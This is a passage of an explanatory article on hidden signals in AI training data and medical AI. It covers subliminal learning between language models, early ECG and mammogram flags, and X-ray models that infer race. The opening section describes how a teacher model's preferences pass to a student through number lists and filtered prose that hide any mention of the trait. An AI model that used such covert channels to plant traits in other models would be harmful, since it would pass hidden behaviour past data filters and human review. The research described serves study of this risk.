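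Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make a large difference. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

Preferences cross between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and filters remove any answer that refers to what it prefers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers. A model from a different family may be learning from the same clues.

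### How a prompt could leave a trace in numbers

The proof concerns a teacher model whose weights have changed, but a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Nature Asia reported that the researchers considered the mechanism unclear when the *Nature* paper came out.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The team measured how a prompt about loving cats shifts the activations on average. This average shift is called a steering vector, and adding it to the activations of a copy without the prompt makes the copy act much as if it had the prompt. The vector changes how the model talks about animals, and it also happens to change which numbers the model writes. A student model that learns to write those numbers acquires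 a similar vector, and therefore the liking for cats.

When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists, they passed on almost none of the trait. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make Qwen prefer the animal, and neither did the number lists. A vector seems to affect numbers differently in each model, which would explain why the trait rarely transfers to an unrelated one.

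Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. A model that favors cats might write more nines, because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the signal, random noise in the weights should weaken it. They added the same noise to teacher and student, and the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, a model from Meta. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal.

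Their other results fit the steering-vector account less well. Students learned to imitate the vector when their teacher had an added steering vector, but not when their teacher had a system prompt. The two teams used different models and computed their vectors from different prompts, so the results may not conflict directly.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most experiments on downloadable models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For each large matrix of weights W₀, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

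W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and a low rank restricts how the student can change. The number α controls the strength of the add-on. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and also tried full fine-tuning. Before training, Qwen named cats in 9.5% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, it did so in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect peaked at higher ranks for some other animals, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

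They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Rank-8 students trained with this prompt named cats in 39.0% of answers when tested with it, but in only 2.6% with no prompt. Other students, trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. For cats and eagles, turning off the add-on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

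Feng and colleagues showed that transfer had peaked at middle LoRA ranks because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Lower ranks needed larger steps. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. Students trained on 25,800 lists named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different lists, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective at high ranks.

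Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks and large datasets both favor simple solutions, and that learning a general preference for cats is simpler than memorizing thousands of lists. For each setting, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, excluding students that became incoherent, so their figures show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would see. Tang and colleagues also transferred a trait in Pythia with full fine-tuning.

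A more lasting limit on the original result is that it depends on the system prompt. Feng and colleagues do not contradict this, because they tested their students with the same default prompt used in training. Other details of training matter too. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, while Hadley and Gultepe got students built on the same model to name the target animal almost every time. A list that seems harmless in one test may therefore pass on a trait in another.

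### Information about the teacher

The pattern in the lists helps predict the teacher's prompt. It is not evidence about cats, so a student that learns to prefer cats has not learned a fact about them. For someone using the student's answers to learn about animals, the pattern would be an artifact of the teacher.

Even the teacher's trait does not always transfer accurately. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student's preference for a related trait can rise more than its preference for the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers also came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it. But the students' stated preferences did differ. They named crimson as their favorite color in 65% of answers if the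 teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

If the teacher has a real skill, however, the student can acquire some of it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on data unrelated to the task. Kitkana and Arora's student learned to read real handwritten digits from images of noise. The teacher had learned from real digits, and its outputs passed on some of this skill to a student with the same starting weights.

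## AI false alarms that came before heart disease and breast cancer

Researchers created the hidden patterns in the relabeled photographs and number lists, so they knew where the patterns came from, but doctors don't have that kind of knowledge about a patient. If an AI model flags someone who appears healthy on the best available test, the flag may be a mistake, or it may rest on a sign the test cannot detect. One way to find out is to wait and see who becomes ill. Researchers have done this with heart tracings and mammograms, mostly by running models on stored test results from patients whose later diagnoses they could look up.

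### Normal hearts that a network flagged as weak

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and quick, but doctors cannot use it to tell how well the heart pumps. They use an echocardiogram for that, an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction. This is the share of blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that each beat pushes out. A healthy heart pushes out more than half.

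Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a neural network on ECGs from 44,959 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, each paired with an echocardiogram. The network used the ECG alone to predict whether a patient's heart pumped weakly, defined as an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. On 52,870 other patients, it reached an AUC of 0.93 and flagged 86.3% of those with weak pumping and 14.3% of those without.

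Cardiologists already knew that some causes of weak pumping, such as blocked arteries, can show up on an ECG, but they could not reliably diagnose weak pumping itself from one. Independent teams in several countries have since built similar models with AUCs above 0.9, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

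Among patients who initially did not have weak pumping, Attia and colleagues found that those the network had flagged later developed it at 4.1 times the rate of those it had not flagged (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). This figure is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly new cases appear among the people in each group who are still free of the condition. Later accounts vary slightly; for example, a Mayo Clinic (2019) summary for doctors described the increase as "fivefold".

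In a 2026 review, *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, Kim, Gala and colleagues put the five-year risk for flagged patients with a normal ejection fraction at about 10%. Roughly nine in ten of these alarms were therefore not followed by illness within five years, a proportion that a hazard ratio does not show.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram Predicted Left Ventricle Diameter as an Independent Risk Factor* (2022) reports a similar result with a different model, developed with more than 110,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. The people this model wrongly flagged also had a higher risk of later heart weakness, after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment is important because a model can estimate a person's biological age from an ECG, as *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes.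 Since older people develop more heart disease, a model that had only learned to recognize old hearts would also produce false alarms that later came true.

The Mayo network did less well among adults in two Russian cities. Kim and colleagues report that its AUC there was 0.82 and that, at the threshold chosen in Minnesota, it flagged only 26.9% of the people with weak pumping. The link between the ECG and the heart's strength still held in this group.

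### Near misses and other kinds of heart disease

Many of the original false positives were near misses. Kim and colleagues report that only 35% of the Mayo network's flags were correct, but 59% of the people it wrongly flagged had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which indicates mild to moderate weakness. In a later test on 16,056 adults, 39.8% of the 474 false positives were in that range.

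A reference standard that turns a continuous measurement into a yes or no can be too coarse to show this. With a cutoff of 35% for ejection fraction, a patient at 35% counts as ill and a patient at 36% as healthy, although their hearts, and probably their ECGs, are almost the same. The network is wrong when it says the second patient is at 35% or less, but it relies on the same pattern that makes it right about the first. Near misses cannot explain the fourfold risk, however, because Kim and colleagues describe that risk in flagged patients whose ejection fraction was normal.

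The share of a model's flags that count as correct can change with the cutoff used to define disease, even when the model stays the same. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, applied a Korean commercial model, AiTiALVSD, to 60,711 ECGs from 40,713 adults who had booked their own health checkups. Only 32 of the ECGs were paired with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the study's definition of weak pumping. The model flagged 377 ECGs, including 29 of those 32, so 7.7% of its flags were correct. When the researchers raised the ejection fraction cutoff to 50%, 24.9% of the same flags were correct.

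Rhee and colleagues also examined the echocardiograms of the 348 false positives and found that only 57 (16.4%) were completely normal. The others had at least one notable heart finding, including 115 cases of coronary artery disease (such as an old heart attack), 71 of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and 37 of valve disease. Among all checkups without weak pumping, only 2.1% involved a history of coronary artery disease, although the two counts may not use the same definition. The model seems to respond to several aspects of the heart, not only the pumping strength that the ejection fraction measures.

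The same study looked for early warnings in patients' older ECGs. The researchers found one for 16 of the 32 cases of weak pumping, typically from about six years before, and report that the model flagged 12 of them. But they also report a median score of 6.8 on the older ECGs, below the flagging threshold of 9.7. If the count and the median describe the same 16 recordings, the model can have flagged at most eight. Medical AI, which makes the model, funded the study.

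### Scans taken too early

A reference standard can also be applied too early. An echocardiogram shows how the heart pumps on the day of the scan, and a heart that is about to weaken may still look normal. Left bundle branch block delays the electrical signal to the left ventricle, so the two sides of the heart no longer contract together. People with this condition are a useful group to study because many have hearts that pump normally at first and weaken over the following years.

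In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the AiTiALVSD model on 1,334 ECGs from 468 patients with left bundle branch block (LBBB). Later scans showed weak pumping (LVSD) in 38% of the false positives and 8.5% of the true negatives (cases correctly left unflagged). After adjustment for age, sex and seven other conditions, the hazard ratio for weak pumping was 5.16 for false positives compared with true negatives.

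There are several reasons to treat the 38% with caution:

- The median follow-up was only 117 days. A quarter of the false positives started with an ejection fraction of 47% or less, so a small drop could take them below the cutoff of 40%.
- The 366 false positives appear to be ECGs rather than people, which means that one patient could count several times.
- The researchers relied on scans in hospital records. Doctors probably rescan the patients they are worried about, and that would raise the number of new cases they find.
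- Some alarms had another likely cause. In 20.5% of the false positives, the patient had already had a heart valve replaced. Lee and colleagues think that such heart disease can change an ECG in ways that mimic weak pumping.

Nine of the eleven authors work for Medical AI and own shares in it.

A larger study with longer follow-up, *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), used a newer version of the model and followed 2,813 patients with the block for an average of 4.1 years. Among patients with an ejection fraction above 40% at the start, those the model flagged developed weak pumping at 12.05 times the rate of those it did not, after adjustment for age, sex and major illnesses. The confidence interval was wide, from 7.60 to 19.10. The two studies drew on the same hospitals over much the same years and tested products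 of the same company, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The model also flagged more than half of the ECGs from patients who did not have weak pumping.

People could see part of the pattern behind these flags. In the 2025 study, the model's scores rose with the QRS duration, which is the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the ventricles, and with the corrected QT interval, which also includes the time the ventricles take to recover. Both are standard measurements that a cardiologist can read from the tracing. But a cardiologist could not combine them with the rest of the tracing into a usable estimate of the ejection fraction.

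Kim and colleagues suggest that some false positives are early disease that an echocardiogram cannot yet show, while Lin and colleagues use "previvors" for people with a hidden but elevated risk. Researchers cannot tell these apart from a hazard ratio. Left bundle branch block, an electrical fault, raises the risk of weak pumping in people whose hearts still pump well. A network that detects a similar fault would predict the disease without detecting it. To find early disease, researchers would need a more sensitive measurement on the day of the ECG, such as how far the heart muscle deforms with each beat. Rhee and colleagues say they did not examine this.

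Shaulian and colleagues describe similar alarms from a Mayo Clinic model that detected a narrowed aortic valve with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 74%. Some patients who appeared to be false positives later developed significant narrowing. Shaulian and colleagues also discuss EAGLE, a randomized trial that gave primary care doctors the results of an ECG model for weak heart pumping. Doctors who had the results diagnosed more cases within 90 days, but nobody has yet shown that patients live longer or better as a result.

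### Marks on the site of a later breast cancer

Mammograms permit a stricter check than ECGs because an AI model can mark the spot that raised its score, and doctors later learn exactly where the cancer grew. Coincidence or the woman's general risk could explain a high score followed by cancer, but they less easily explain a mark on the spot where the cancer grew.

The Norwegian woman whose cancer appeared where AI had earlier marked her mammogram was one of 61 in the study by Martiniussen and colleagues. The researchers started with 281 women whose cancer the national screening program had found and who had also been screened two and four years earlier. They used two AI models, a commercial one from Lunit and one from the Norwegian Computing Center, and selected every woman for whom at least one model had ranked both earlier mammograms in the riskiest 10% of all examinations. The Lunit model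 did so for 43 women (15%) and the Norwegian model for 47 (17%), with 29 women in both groups.

Two radiologists then reviewed each woman's three mammograms, knowing where the cancer had appeared. They recorded whether a mark lay on that spot in at least one of the two views and what they could see there themselves.

| | Lunit model | Norwegian model |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the cancer site, 4 years before diagnosis | 61% | 57% |
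| Mark on the cancer site, 2 years before | 81% | 75% |
| Mark on the cancer site, at diagnosis | 98% | 94% |
| Correctly marked images that radiologists called negative or non-specific, 4 years before | 89% | 89% |
| The same, 2 years before | 89% | 83% |

The radiologists rated an image "negative" if they found nothing at the site, and "non-specific" if they could see something but would probably not have called the woman back for it. Of the 26 images that the Lunit model had marked correctly four years ahead, they rated 13 negative and 10 non-specific. For the Norwegian model, the figures were 15 and 9 out of 27. So about half of these marks were on tissue that looked normal even to radiologists who knew where to look, and at least another third were on something visible that they considered unimportant.

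Some of the visible group showed specks of calcium on earlier mammograms. At diagnosis, 12 of the 61 cancers appeared as a dense area containing these specks. In seven of the 12, the radiologists could see specks without a dense area two years earlier, and in two they could already see them four years earlier. Nobody acted on the specks at the time because most are harmless. The most common feature at diagnosis was a mass with spikes radiating from it, which none of the earlier mammograms showed.

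The study is small, and because the researchers chose women who later developed cancer, it cannot show how often such a mark is followed by cancer. Even among these 281 women, each model gave two high scores to fewer than one in five. Among women with two high scores, the Lunit model marked the site of the later cancer on a normal-looking image four years ahead in 13, or just under 5% of the 281. The Norwegian model did so in just over 5% of the 281.

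These numbers are still higher than we would expect if the scores had nothing to do with later cancer. In that case, no more than about 10% of women would have scored in the riskiest 10% twice, and probably fewer, because only one examination in ten can be in that group. The study does not report how often a mark would land on the right spot by chance, but the marks moved closer to the cancer as diagnosis approached, which random marks would not do.

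### Comparing a woman's two breasts

The models might have learned to recognize something about the woman or the clinic, such as her age or the machine's settings. Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) report data relevant to this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*. They ran the Lunit model on three consecutive screenings of 116,495 Norwegian women, of whom 1,607 developed breast cancer, and compared each woman's two breasts.

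Among women whose cancer was found at the third screening, the breast that later developed it had an average score of 19.2 out of 100 at the first screening, about four years earlier. Their other breasts averaged 9.5, and the breasts of women who stayed free of cancer averaged 7.1. A woman's two breasts have the same age and family history, and the clinic images them on the same day, usually with the same machine. None of these can explain why one breast scored twice as high as the other, so something in the image of that breast must have raised the score.

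The signal was weak in most women. Half of the breasts that later developed cancer scored below 3.7, and a few very high scores pulled up the average. At the first screening, the AUC for telling women with a later screen-detected cancer from women without cancer was only 0.64. It rose to 0.73 at the second screening and 0.97 at the third, when the cancer was present. Gjesvik and colleagues point out that 0.64 is within the range of established risk calculators, which use information such as family history. The Tyrer–Cuzick model, for example, has had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.71. A model built to find existing tumors thus did not predict future ones very well, but it did about as well as tools designed for that purpose.

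### Ten years of mammograms in Sweden

In a Swedish study published in *Radiology*, Sarah Hickman and colleagues applied three commercial AI systems to 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 women, as HealthDay (2026) reported. They set each system's threshold at 90% specificity, so it flagged 10% of the women without cancer. Among women who were later diagnosed, the systems flagged between 12.7% and 17.0% ten years before diagnosis, 19.0% to 19.7% six years before, and 23.3% to 25.2% four years before. Two years before diagnosis, the best system flagged 39.3%, according to *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*, an article from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal.

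Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told RSNA that about 20% of breast cancers show signs that AI can detect some six years before diagnosis. The data support a smaller number, because a system that flags 10% of women who never get cancer would also flag about 10% of future patients whose images contained no sign of it. If 11% of future patients had a detectable sign and the system flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag about 20% in total. The weakest result at ten years, 12.7%, is barely above the 10% background rate.

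When all the screenings before the one that detected the cancer were combined, the three systems had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, close to the Norwegian 0.64. Breast density, a risk factor that radiologists can see and already record, had an AUC of 0.57, so the systems picked up more than density.

The study has two limitations. In the dataset, 38.5% of the women had cancer, far more than in any screening program, so the share of correct flags in this group would not apply elsewhere. The researchers also did not check whether high scores matched the place where the cancer later appeared (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so some of the early flags may have been on the wrong spot or in the wrong breast.

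American data show the same rise over time. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 817 women with breast cancer and 53,197 women without it, using a model that estimates a woman's five-year risk from her mammogram. The scores rose over successive screenings in the women who developed cancer and stayed level in the others, according to HealthDay (2026).

### Flags without cancer and cancers without flags

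The studies that begin with cancer patients leave out most of the women a model would flag. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 high-scoring mammograms from women without cancer. Specks of calcium alone accounted for 72% of the Lunit model's marks and 68% of the Norwegian model's. The radiologists found something at the marked spot in all but one of the 120 examinations.

These false alarms also had a visible basis in clusters of calcium specks, which are associated with a somewhat higher risk of breast cancer. The models responded to a real feature but were poor at telling its harmless forms from its dangerous ones. In the women without cancer, three-quarters of the specks were of a hazy type that is often harmless, while in a comparison group with cancer, the most common type was fine and irregular.

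Radiologists could also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which neither model could do. A speck that has not changed in years is reassuring. When the reviewers had earlier images to compare, they rated 93% of the images without cancer as normal. Without earlier images, they rated 58% as normal, even though they knew that none of these women had cancer.

The two Norwegian reviews are hard to compare directly because they used different thresholds, and the review of women without cancer included only images that both models had scored highly. The radiologists also knew which group they were looking at. Marks on normal-looking tissue were common among women who later had cancer and almost absent among women who did not, which might mean that such marks deserve more attention than marks on calcium. Testing this would require collecting marks on normal-looking tissue without knowing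 the outcomes, and then counting the cancers.

Another Norwegian study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for doubt. It examined 46 interval cancers, which doctors find between a negative screening and the next one. The women had been screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. A third AI model, Transpara, marked the correct location in 16 cases (35%) and only a wrong location in 11 (24%). It gave the remaining 19 a low score and no mark.

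Even in hindsight, the radiologists found no sign of cancer in 19 of the 46 screening images. Transpara had correctly marked only one of those 19. But 46 cases are too few to settle whether the model can detect cancers that people cannot see, and Moshina and colleagues mention that an earlier version did considerably better at this on ordinary mammograms. Interval cancers may also be harder to predict because many grow quickly and may have left little trace at the screening.

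If researchers checked only whether a high or intermediate score came before a cancer, they would count all 27 marked cases as early detections. Checking the location as well rules out 11 of them, because the AI marked the wrong place.

### What an early flag would mean for one woman

None of these studies directly gives the chance that a woman with an early flag will develop cancer. We can estimate it from three numbers. Let p be the share of women who will have the cancer in question, s the model's sensitivity (the share of those women whom it flags) and c its specificity. The share of flagged women who will have the cancer is then

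sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

BreastScreen Norway finds 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so let p be 0.0062. From the Swedish results six years before diagnosis, take s = 0.20 and c = 0.90. Among 100,000 women:

- 620 will have a cancer, and the model flags 124 of them.
- 99,380 will not, and the model flags 9,938 of them.

That makes 10,062 flags, of which 124 (1.2%) come before a cancer. A flagged woman's risk is about twice the average of 0.62%, because the model flags 20% of future patients and 10% of other women. The model misses 496 of the 620 cancers, so an unflagged woman's risk is only slightly below average, at about 0.55%.

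This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a cancer rate from Norway with accuracy figures from Sweden and counts only the cancers that one later round of screening would find. If we add the 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations in Norway, the risk after a flag rises to about 1.6%. Over many years, both flagged and unflagged women would develop more cancers than this.

Cancer is rare, so the 1.2% is not evidence against a real signal. Martiniussen and colleagues warn that offering extra scans based on a high score alone would sharply increase the number of women called back, adding to anxiety and the strain on clinics. They see more promise in using the scores to decide how often a woman should be screened.

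With a stricter threshold, each flag is more likely to precede cancer, but the model misses more cancers. Gjesvik and colleagues calculated the results of counting only the highest 1% of scores as flags. At the first of the three screenings, the Lunit model would have flagged 73 of the 1,607 women who later had cancer and 849 of the 114,888 who did not. About 8% of these flagged women later had cancer, compared with 1.4% of all the women in the study. The model would have missed the other 1,534 cancers, more than 95% of the total.

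## X-rays that reveal race and X-rays that seem to reveal beer drinking

In the heart and breast studies, researchers had to wait to see whether a patient fell ill before they could tell whether an early flag was right. They can check predictions of race and diet immediately, because patients have already reported both on a form. AI models have predicted both from X-rays, although radiologists know of no sign of either in the images. The predictions are clearly better than guessing, and the hard part is finding out what the models base them on.

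### Race from a chest X-ray

Radiologists widely assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image classifiers to identify race from chest X-rays. The X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three American collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Patients reported their own race, and the study covered only those who were Asian, Black or White. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, and point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

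On new patients from the same collection, the models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers also tested each model on the other two collections, where the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. For example, a model trained only on Boston X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 for recognizing Black patients in Atlanta. Unlike the pneumonia model that relied on a hospital's metal token, these models performed nearly as well at new hospitals.

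Results were similar when models used other kinds of images to tell Black patients from White ones. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from other collections. It was about 0.9 for neck and hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

### Explanations that did not fit

Gichoya and colleagues looked for something that differs between racial groups and also affects the image. They measured how well each candidate predicts race by itself. For some, they also measured how well the image models predicted race among patients who were alike in that respect.

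| Possible clue | AUC from the clue alone | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar body mass |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 among patients with no recorded finding |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 on all mammograms |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 on all mammograms |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | Above 0.95 on all chest X-rays |

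Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had found that Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The researchers cut off the brightest part of the range so that bone no longer stood out. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert, although the researchers concede that some bone may have remained visible.

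One of their results fits less well. A model trained on X-rays in which diseases were equally common in each group had an AUC of only 0.75, which the paper lists but does not discuss. Balancing the diseases may have left too few images to learn from, or diseases may matter more than the other tests suggest. The high AUCs among patients with no recorded finding make the second explanation less likely.

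The researchers also could not trace the signal to one part of the image. Models could predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the whole image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and models given only a single square usually did almost as well as those given the whole image.

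A filter can remove either an image's fine texture or its coarse structure, such as the outline of the chest. Models predicted race well from heavily blurred images without the texture. They also did well on images with only the texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the models did better than guessing.

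These tests show that the information is spread widely through the image, so removing one clue leaves many others. They do not rule out that a combination of ordinary clues could explain race detection. The paper's abstract states that race detection "is not due to proxies", but its discussion says that several features together may be partly responsible.

### What shades of gray contribute

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) recorded what percentage of the pixels in each of 298,827 chest X-rays had each shade of gray, but not where those pixels were. A white pixel in the lung therefore counted the same as a white pixel in the shoulder.

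Decision trees trained on these counts had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74 in the individual collections. The paper's headline AUC is 0.77, for telling Black patients from everyone else in all the collections combined, but the trees' accuracy and AUC for this task may have been swapped. The paper lists them as 68.5% and 0.772, while a neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same task.

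Shades of gray are therefore informative, but they come nowhere near 0.97 on their own. It would be wrong to conclude that something much stronger must account for the rest, because weak clues can add up, as they did in the earlier example with 100 noisy measurements. Suppose a clue follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with averages d standard deviations apart. Its AUC is

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of about 0.74. Combining n independent clues of this strength multiplies d by √n, so 13 of them give a d of about 2.67 and an AUC of 0.97. Real clues overlap, so a model would need more than 13, but none of them would have to be strong.

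It is also unclear what the gray counts measure. Burns and colleagues note that body build still affects the counts, since a larger body absorbs more of the beam. They repeated the test on male inpatients aged 60 to 80 whose X-rays came from the same scanner model with similar settings. A neural network using only the gray counts had an AUC of 0.69 for telling Black from White patients, compared with 0.65 in the much larger unrestricted group. Age, sex and those settings evidently do not explain the signal.

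### How the hospital took the picture

If hospitals tend to X-ray patients of one race differently from patients of another, a model can predict race from the procedure. For instance, the beam may pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back, and staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 X-rays. Front-to-back images had more than three times the odds of being labeled with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The study attributes such differences partly to the technique and partly to the patients, so the view contains information about who is being treated.

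In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Lotter argued that acquisition parameters, the technical choices made in taking an X-ray, influence how AI recognizes race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, list the X-ray view among the major contributors that Lotter identified, but do not quantify its share.

The X-ray view could not produce the whole result without other clues. For a clue with only two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often each group has one of those values. For the view alone to reach 0.97, a hospital would have to use one view for, say, 97% of Black patients and 3% of White patients.

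Scanner settings seem to matter even less for models that use the whole image. Burns and colleagues trained networks on Emory X-rays from one make and model of machine, and the AUC was 0.99 whether or not they also restricted the voltage and exposure. Gichoya and colleagues found that models trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital location still predicted race. These results do not rule out effects from how staff position patients or which ward they use the machine in.

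*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for differences between two groups of X-rays. The system takes 20 images from each group, proposes differences in words, and then scores each proposal on all the images. When it compared racial groups, it pointed to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. But it finds only differences that fit in a phrase, and its first suggestion was right in only 47% of test cases with known answers. The result supports Lotter's explanation but doesn't rule out an anatomical difference that nobody has a name for.

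Age and sex explain a little more. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested a Stanford-trained model on Boston X-rays after changing the mix of patients so that White patients were more often female and other patients more often male. The AUC for telling the two groups apart fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. A similar change in the groups' ages lowered it to 0.85. The researchers suggest that models may predict race mainly through other features of this kind, but a model that still reaches 0.85 must have a good deal of other information.

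### Cropping the image

Sutariya and Petersen asked whether simple editing could remove racial information from a model that diagnoses disease. They trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to detect diseases, froze it, and then trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert, far below the AUCs of models trained from the start to predict race.

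On CheXpert, cropping every image to a box around the lungs reduced the race AUC to 0.593. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a small margin reduced it to 0.566, removing nearly half of the advantage over guessing. Adjusting the contrast had no effect. Blacking out also lowered the AUC for disease from 0.742 to 0.696, while cropping barely changed it. But on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train the network, none of the three methods changed the race AUC much.

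These results suggest that areas outside the lungs contain some of the information that carries over to another hospital. They can't be subtracted from the 0.97, because the network had learned to detect disease and retained only some of an X-ray's information about race.

A similar experiment with MRI scans of the heart gave a clearer answer. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that models could distinguish Black from White participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, from a single image. The areas that most affected the models' answers were often fat under the skin and artifacts from the scanning process. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. The year of the scan was also linked to the results for Black participants, perhaps because the scanning procedure changed over time. The heart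 itself therefore contributed little, and the models could have been using real features of the body, such as fat, artifacts of the scanning process, or both.

None of this proves that a diagnostic model bases its diagnoses on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network can compute features that happen to predict race while its final layer combines them in a way that makes race irrelevant. According to Sutariya and Petersen, later tests by the same group found about as much racial information in single-disease models as in a network trained only on everyday photographs.

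### Outside the United States

The three collections that Gichoya and colleagues used all come from American hospitals. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) trained models on American chest X-rays and applied them to seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam. The models that predicted sex and age still worked in most of these places. The race models gave implausible answers, since the shares of patients they assigned to each race differed substantially from census figures.

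A census is a weak standard for a hospital in Brazil or Spain, whose patients may differ from the general population. It is a much better standard for the Asian countries in the study, where more than 99% of people fit the American census category "Asian". A model that had learned a bodily trait shared by Asian patients should have put nearly all patients from these countries in that category.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. The models may have learned something specific to American society or American hospitals. Or the useful features may also exist abroad, but differences in equipment shift the scores, so that a patient who should count as "Asian" falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. Such a shift would not affect an AUC, but nobody can calculate one where almost all patients belong to the same group. The sex and age models still worked on the different equipment, which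 counts somewhat against the second explanation.

### Beer and refried beans from a knee X-ray

Hill and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, November 2024) chose a task where a bodily explanation was hard to believe. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project on worn joints whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* reports that there were 5,000 X-rays.

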